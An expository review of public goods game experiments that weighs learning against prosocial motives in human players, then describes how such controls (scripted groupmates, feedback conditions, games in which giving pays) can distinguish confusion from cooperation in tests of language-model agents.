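Bayer and colleagues' learning rule matched the number game well but the ordinary game badly. The poor match is weaker evidence against learning than it seems, because the rule keeps simulated contributions from settling near zero, however well a player has learned. A simulated player who gives nothing twice in a row picks at random from 0 to 20 in the next round, because two identical choices provide no comparison.

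### Is a changed game evidence about the original?

*Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* (Camerer, 2013) responded to the black-box experiment by arguing that evidence from various treatments, cultures and the brain supports the view that people are prosocial rather than mistaken. Burton-Chellew and Guérin also cite Camerer for the objection that modifying a public goods game makes it a different game, so behaviour may change in unknown ways.

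This is a reasonable objection to comparing averages. People who know nothing about a black box will probably put in about half their coins, because they have no reason to prefer either extreme. People who understand an ordinary game could also give half on average, if some are generous and others selfish. The two groups would start at the same level for unrelated reasons. Similar declines are harder to dismiss as coincidence, but Bayer and colleagues found a slower decline, which shows that the similarity depends on the instructions.

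The black box does have one advantage over computer groupmates, because it gives players no groupmates to be fair to. Someone might give to a computer out of habit, because the game still looks social. After the 2021 version of the experiment, only five of 216 participants mentioned anything that could suggest they thought it was about other people, while most wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

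### Changing only what players see

Burton-Chellew and Guérin tried to answer the objection by keeping the ordinary game and its standard instructions and varying only the feedback. The 616 participants in Lausanne knew they were playing with three other people, and the groups stayed the same for nine rounds. Each participant had 20 units of money per round, and m was 0.4. After each round, participants saw the others' contributions, their own earnings, both, or neither, depending on their group.

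| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round, percentage points | Groups whose contributions fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. If the decline came mainly from disappointment with groupmates, contributions should have fallen fastest among players who could see what their groupmates gave.

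Players who saw only their earnings could have worked out the others' contributions. Someone who gives 10 units and earns 22 can calculate that the group account held 30, so the others gave 20 between them. Burton-Chellew and Guérin answered this objection well by showing that contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster when players who already saw the others' contributions also saw their own earnings. People who fully understood the game would have learned nothing new from this, because they could already calculate their earnings.

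Showing players their earnings might also have made them think more about money without teaching them anything. But they played one round with computers before the main game and another afterwards. Average giving to computers fell from 41 per cent to between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on the feedback, and it fell more among people who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with human groupmates doesn't easily explain this drop.

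Learning was far from complete, however. By the last round, people who had seen their earnings were giving less than 20 per cent to their human groupmates, but every treatment group gave the computers at least 27 per cent immediately afterwards. If people had cut their contributions only because they had come to understand the payoffs, they would not have given the computers more. Some may have given people less out of disappointment. Others may have made the assurance-game mistake and given the computers more because they expected more from random choices than from people who had been giving little.

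Burton-Chellew and Guérin called the effect of seeing others' contributions "small or negligible". The effect was not statistically significant, but the estimated rate of decline nearly doubled, from 1.0 to 1.9 points a round. Only 21 groups saw nothing, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly slower decline to one 2.2 points a round faster. The evidence that earnings matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that others' contributions do not.

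Other researchers have found effects of both kinds of information. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) found that cooperation fell more slowly when players by default had no information about the others' contributions, and attributed this to players' beliefs about one another. That supports the disappointment account. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that people in a competitive game cooperated less in the long run when they could see their own payoffs. Although this was not a public goods game, the result makes it less likely that the effect of seeing earnings is unique to the Lausanne experiment.

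### What players said they wanted

At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked 568 of the participants which of four descriptions best fitted their motives when playing with people. Of these, 54 per cent chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 6 per cent making more than others, 28 per cent avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12 per cent earning the most for the group even at their own expense.

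The experimenters considered 60 per cent a lower bound on the share of participants with selfish or competitive motives, since people tend not to admit to them. But participants answered after the game, when many had cut their contributions, so some may have described how they ended up playing rather than how they began. If the other 40 per cent meant what they said, their kindness could account for much of the giving, especially in the early rounds.

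Only 25 per cent of all participants correctly said that a player's own best contribution does not depend on what the others give. Of those who got this wrong, 77 per cent had given something to the computers just beforehand, compared with 49 per cent of those who got it right. Some of the people who gave to the computers and then answered correctly may have worked out the answer only when they read the question.

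### Comparing 237 published games

Learning from earnings should be easier in some public goods games than in others. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), Burton-Chellew and West used this difference to test the two explanations on 237 published games with 17,940 participants.

They calculated how much influence players have over their own earnings. Take a group of three with 20 tokens each and m at 0.4. A player's own choice can change their earnings by up to 12 tokens (0.6 × 20), while the other two players' choices can change them by up to 16 (0.4 × 40). The player controls 12 of a possible range of 28, or 43 per cent. In a group of twelve, the others can change the player's earnings by up to 88, and the player's influence falls to 12 per cent. The general formula is:

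influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m × (n − 1))

When influence is low, changes in what others give outweigh the effect of a player's own choice on the player's payoff. Learners should therefore cut their contributions more slowly in large groups and at high returns. This should not happen with fair-minded players who match others, because the gap in earnings between two group members does not depend on m or n.

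Burton-Chellew and West first used black boxes to test the prediction about learners. In groups of three with m at 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds. When they raised the group size to twelve or m to 0.8, contributions still averaged just over 50 per cent at the end. In their 2022 experiment, which used computer groupmates inside the box, people in these harder conditions did learn if they had 40 rounds, but still contributed more than a quarter of their coins at the end.

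The published games showed the same pattern. Contributions began at 49 per cent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, falling faster where players had more influence. The analysis controlled for the number of rounds, whether players knew which round was the last, whether groups stayed together, and what information players received. The early experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas also fits the pattern, since contributions fell sharply when m was 0.3 and hardly at all when it was 0.75. In a group of four, a player's influence is 44 per cent when m is 0.3 and 10 per cent when it is 0.75.

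Burton-Chellew and West compared their model with several based on kindness, using scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra complexity. Some of these models assumed that players dislike unfairness, and others that cooperators are more patient when giving does more good. They also tried all 14 combinations of group size, m and round number and picked the best, which gave that combination an unfair advantage. None of these models fitted as well as the one based on influence.

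### What the rate of decline can say about motives

The result is good evidence against the simplest matching model, in which neither group size nor m affects how fast contributions fall. It is weaker evidence against kindness in general, because influence is closely related to the cost of being kind. A pure altruist gives when the weight they put on others' payoffs exceeds (1 − m) / (m × (n − 1)), and this threshold always ranks games in the same order as influence.

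| Group size | m | Influence | Altruist gives if they value others' earnings above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 0.13 |

If people lose patience sooner when giving costs them a lot and helps others little, contributions should therefore fall fastest in the same games. The kindness models that Burton-Chellew and West tested included the total benefit to the others, but not the ratio of that benefit to the giver's cost. A model that used this ratio would be very hard to tell apart from theirs.

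They also assumed that the mix of conditional cooperators and free riders is the same at every group size and return. But in Baader and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemmas, people reciprocated cooperation more often when it cost them less. If people likewise match others' contributions more fully at a higher m, contributions will fall more slowly there even if nobody is learning.

A further result favours learning over patient kindness. In 27 of the games, players could see what each groupmate gave and earned, so they did not have to rely on their own results to learn that low contributors earn more. Influence no longer had a significant effect in these games, as the learning account predicts. Patient altruists would have had the same reasons to persist or give up as in the other games, although rivalry could have changed their behaviour once they saw who was earning more.

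The other result comes from ten games in which m was above 1, so giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Players contributed 66 per cent on average at the start, and contributions rose faster, or fell more slowly, where they had more influence. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just ten games and 255 players, but the pattern is hard to explain without some learning.

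Even if learning causes the relationship, we cannot tell from averages how many players are learners. Suppose ten players each start by contributing half of their tokens. Six learn from their earnings, and the other four willingly give half in every round. In an easy game, the learners might fall to 10 per cent, bringing the group average down to 26 per cent. In a hard game, they might stay at 50 per cent, and so would the average. Contributions would fall faster in the easy game, as Burton-Chellew and West found, even though four of the ten players were kind throughout.

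Their conclusion that humans in general "are not altruistically motivated to benefit others" therefore goes further than the comparison can support. They acknowledge that they had only aggregate data and point to other experiments for evidence about individuals. They also say they do not rule out altruistic preferences such as fairness, but argue that researchers have exaggerated their importance.

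*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) accepts the learning account, citing the 237-game comparison and the Lausanne experiment as evidence that people eventually learn not to cooperate when that pays best.

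## Using these controls in tests of AI agents

Researchers now have AI agents play public goods games to find out whether the agents will cooperate when they act on people's behalf. The agents are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, which read a description of the game and reply with a contribution. A model that contributes 60 per cent of its tokens may be willing to give up some of its own payoff to benefit its groupmates, or it may have misread the payoffs, and the amount alone doesn't distinguish the two.

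Poor play can also look like selfishness. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which two players had to choose the same option but preferred different ones. People usually take turns. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, perhaps because it was greedy or because it did not work out that taking turns would earn it more.

Most early comparisons of AI agents with people left this question open. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found that two of three models cooperated more than people do in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. These differences could come from the models' willingness to cooperate, their understanding of the game or both.

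### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played in a group of four and had 100 points, which it could either keep or give in full. The experimenters doubled the gifts and split them equally among the group, so m was 0.5. They ran the single-round game 100 times per model.

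| Developer | Ordinary model | Gave | Reasoning model | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Li and Shirado concluded that reasoning makes models put individual gain first, and borrowed their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak's work on quick decisions. The dispute over why people contribute suggests that reasoning may instead correct mistakes. When the selfish optimum is zero, correcting a selfish player's mistake always lowers giving. Recalde and colleagues could tell carelessness from generosity only because they also used a game with a high selfish optimum, and Li and Shirado's public goods game had no such version.

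Reasoning may also change a model's goal without changing its understanding of the game. When the experimenters had GPT-4o break its decision into steps, giving fell from 96 per cent with one step to 33 per cent with fifteen. The instructions had not told the model what to aim for, but in one five-step trial its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. At the start of each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. The members of each group shared their pot after it was multiplied by 1.6. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, gave 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4.

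As a check, the experimenters changed the factor to 1.2 and 2.5 and described the game as a community project. Llama gave about 94 per cent at both of these factors and at the original one. Its agents nearly always joined the same group, so m ranged from about 0.17 to 0.36 and giving never directly raised an agent's own payoff. Llama's behaviour was stable across these checks, but either a firm willingness to cooperate or a habit of giving nearly everything would explain it.

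### Giving that helps nobody

In the early experiments, people gave roughly half as much to computers as to other people. To run this control on a model, an experimenter would use scripted groupmates and state in the instructions that these groupmates earn nothing.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran a test much like this one on five models. Six copies of the same model each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, a disaster wiped out everyone's savings with a known probability. The pool returned nothing, so when that probability was zero, contributing reduced a player's own savings without helping anyone.

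The original instructions used the word "disaster" and included a statement that the group "must" reach the target. A second version used neutral words. A third kept the neutral words and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average payment, out of 40 units, when there was no risk.

| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, selfish aim stated |
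|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models contributed when contributing was pointless. Houser and Kurzban's subtraction would count all of these contributions as confusion, but Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped once the instructions gave them a selfish aim, which shows they could work out that contributing was a waste. Without an aim, they probably fell back on an equal split of the target, 2 units per player per round. People who match computers' contributions out of habit may be doing something similar.

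GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk without any prompting, which makes its payments at other risk levels better evidence that it was responding to the stakes. But under the original wording, it paid about 20 units at both 10 and 90 per cent risk. At 10 per cent, a risk-neutral player who cared about the group would have paid nothing, because a group that pays nothing keeps 36 units per player on average, compared with 20 if everyone pays a fair share.

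Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners who each contributed 4 units every round, enough to reach the target alone in six rounds. After the pool reached the target, Grok contributed another 16 units on average and Qwen another 8. The instructions did not show the running total, so some of this excess may be due to addition errors.

### Asking for both optima

Experimenters can keep a comprehension check from affecting a model's play by asking the question in a separate conversation. Huynh and colleagues did this at three levels of risk. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified whether paying a fair share or paying nothing was more profitable, and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their payments hardly changed. A model can therefore be able to identify the more profitable strategy and still not follow it when playing.

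The choice of question matters as much with models as with people. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) quizzed models on the rules, anonymity, reputation types and matching system of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Every model scored 100 per cent, but the quizzes did not ask which choice was best. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on a game about rival AI developers. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always looked up a one-round payoff correctly, but it calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Many of Cotten and colleagues' students had a milder version of this problem, as they could do the payoff sums but could not find the dominant strategy. An experimenter should therefore also ask a model the own-best, group-best and dependence questions.

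In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) found models that knew what helping another agent would cost them and helped anyway. An agent could answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a fee to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. Helping made the team succeed, and the agent received a share of the team's reward. With scripted partners, helping earned the agent more only if its share was larger than 0.35 plus the fee, so at a fee of 0.10 it needed more than 45 per cent.

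GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all identified the more profitable choice 100 per cent of the time. Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Fable helped in 98 per cent of the choices where helping lost it money, and Opus in 46 per cent. Because both models could identify the more profitable choice, misunderstood payoffs are a poor explanation for their helping at a loss.

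But Fable behaved very differently when the other agent was another copy of the model instead of a script. It then uncovered the hazard in 56 per cent of cases when this was free and in 6 per cent when there was a fee of 0.15. If the first result shows a disposition to help, that disposition depends heavily on the set-up.

### Versions in which giving pays

Recalde and colleagues exposed errors by moving the selfish optimum. An experimenter can do the same with a model by raising m above 1 or comparing two interior equilibria. A model that gives the same amount wherever the optimum lies is not following the payoffs.

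*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) made a change of this kind to a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so that each player earned the most by cooperating, whatever the other did. Three of ten models still defected in the last round, although it gained them nothing. One of them, Qwen3-32B, cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Last-round defection is the textbook move in the ordinary game, so these models may have been repeating it out of familiarity. An experimenter who ran only the ordinary game would have taken the defection for self-interest.

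### Explaining the payoffs without supplying an aim

Experimenters can give an AI agent the explanation of the best choices that Granulo and colleagues gave their students, whose contributions did not fall significantly. The wording should be neutral and not advise the agent whether to put its own interest or the group's first.

Huynh and colleagues' third version told the models to care only about their own cash. A model that then stops contributing has followed an instruction, so we learn little about what it would do if left to choose. The researchers acknowledge that they had no matching version with a group aim. Without one, they cannot tell whether the models responded to having a clear aim or to that aim being selfish.

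A better test would vary the explanation and the aim separately. If explaining the payoffs alone reduces giving, the model had probably misread them. If giving falls only when the instructions supply a selfish aim, the model was following another aim or a default. Li and Shirado's reasoning steps may have changed both at once.

### Feedback over rounds

A language model normally has no record of earlier rounds except what the experimenter puts in the next prompt. Experimenters can therefore easily reproduce Burton-Chellew and Guérin's four feedback conditions to check whether an agent is learning from its own earnings or responding to the other players' contributions.

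Bin Tareaf's public goods game shows why this would be useful. Four copies of a model played ten rounds with 20 points each and m at 0.4. For eight of eleven models, first-round giving was close to the human level of about half. Over the later rounds, giving fell in only one of the eleven models, did not change in three and rose in seven. Gemma-2's giving, for example, rose from 50 to 99 per cent. These models may have been reciprocating with a little extra each time, or they may have inferred that giving raised their own earnings because everyone's earnings rose together, as in the assurance-game mistake. If they made that mistake, a Gemma agent among scripted groupmates who always give 10 points should stop increasing its gifts once it sees that giving more earns it nothing extra.

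The number of earlier rounds an agent can see also matters. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout cooperated 54 per cent of the time in a trust game when it could see one earlier round, and 7 per cent when it could see forty. Two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same model simply because they showed it different amounts of history.

A known last round can distinguish strategic cooperation from kindness. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a strategic player would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for Claude, but allows that Claude may not reason backwards from the end of the game. To stop cooperating in round ten, however, it would only have to notice that no rounds are left.

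### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each give 60 per cent of their tokens in the standard game, with groups of four, 20 tokens each and m at 0.4. They play a single round, so neither can gain by encouraging the others to contribute. We then run two more versions, one in which the groupmates are scripts that earn nothing, and one in which each contributed token returns 1.2 tokens to every member, including the giver.

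| Version | Selfish optimum | Agent A gives | Agent B gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Scripted groupmates who earn nothing | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| Each token returns 1.2 | 100% | 55% | 98% |

Agent A gives 9 tokens when nobody can benefit, three quarters of the 12 it gives in the standard game. When giving pays, it keeps 9 tokens, which costs it 1.8 tokens and each groupmate 10.8. Neither a selfish agent nor a kind one would knowingly do this. A spiteful agent might, to get ahead of the others, but it would not have given 60 per cent in the standard game. The selfish optimum rises from giving nothing in the standard game to giving everything when giving pays, yet A gives 5 percentage points less.

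Agent B gives almost nothing when nobody benefits and almost everything when giving raises its own earnings, so it responds to the payoffs in both cases. In the standard game it knowingly gives up 7.2 tokens so that its groupmates gain 14.4 in total. Its 60 per cent contribution is therefore evidence that it is disposed to cooperate, though we would need further tests to tell altruism from a wish for equal earnings.

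We cannot conclude that A is selfish. It gives 15 points more when groupmates benefit, which could be a little kindness on top of a habit of giving about half, or could be chance. If A's gifts typically vary by 30 points from one run to the next, we can measure the difference only to within about 19 points with 20 runs of each version, and to within about 8 with 100 runs of each.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

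The control with scripted groupmates assumes that ordinary groupmates earn something. In Li and Shirado's single-round game, the instructions mentioned "three other participants", but the points were worth nothing to anyone. For a model, the standard game and the control may then differ only in wording. An experimenter has to specify who benefits, for example by paying real people according to what each groupmate earns, and tell the model. The description of groupmates does affect play, because *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves changed their contributions by up to 4 points.

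The agent's own earnings raise the same difficulty. A model with no stated aim and no use for points may have no goal that its choice could fail to serve, so we can hardly call it confused. The experimenter should say whom the agent is playing for. Even then, an agent that gives a client's money to the group may be acting generously but doing its job badly.

Models have also probably read about these experiments. Agent B might have learned that people give about half in public goods games and copied them, while solving the two less familiar versions from scratch. Its scores would then wrongly suggest a disposition. New cover stories help. For example, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between a green and a blue project. Asking a model whether it recognises the game is less useful, because Bin Tareaf found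 that recognition did not predict behaviour.

Details that leave the incentives unchanged can also matter a lot. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, one model's cooperation fell by 58 points. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and models reacted in different ways. Experimenters should repeat each control with several wordings before treating a gap like Agent A's 15 points as real.

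Unlike most human players, models can write out their reasons with every decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify these explanations. Among the models that sustained cooperation, 85 per cent of the explanations for contributions cited maximising payoffs and 92 per cent cited cooperation. Llama, for example, wrote that giving all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". With all seven agents in one group, each token returned only 0.23 to its giver, so this reasoning is the assurance-game mistake or something close to it. But Llama also cited possible rewards from groupmates for large contributors, which could have made giving profitable.

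Malenfant's models sometimes wrote that helping would leave them worse off and that they would help anyway, to prevent the other agent's unsafe choice. This is better evidence of willingness to help than general praise for cooperation, because it correctly states what helping does to the model's own payoff. But a model's explanation may have little to do with its choice. Huynh and colleagues' models gave correct answers about the payoffs and then paid the same amount regardless.
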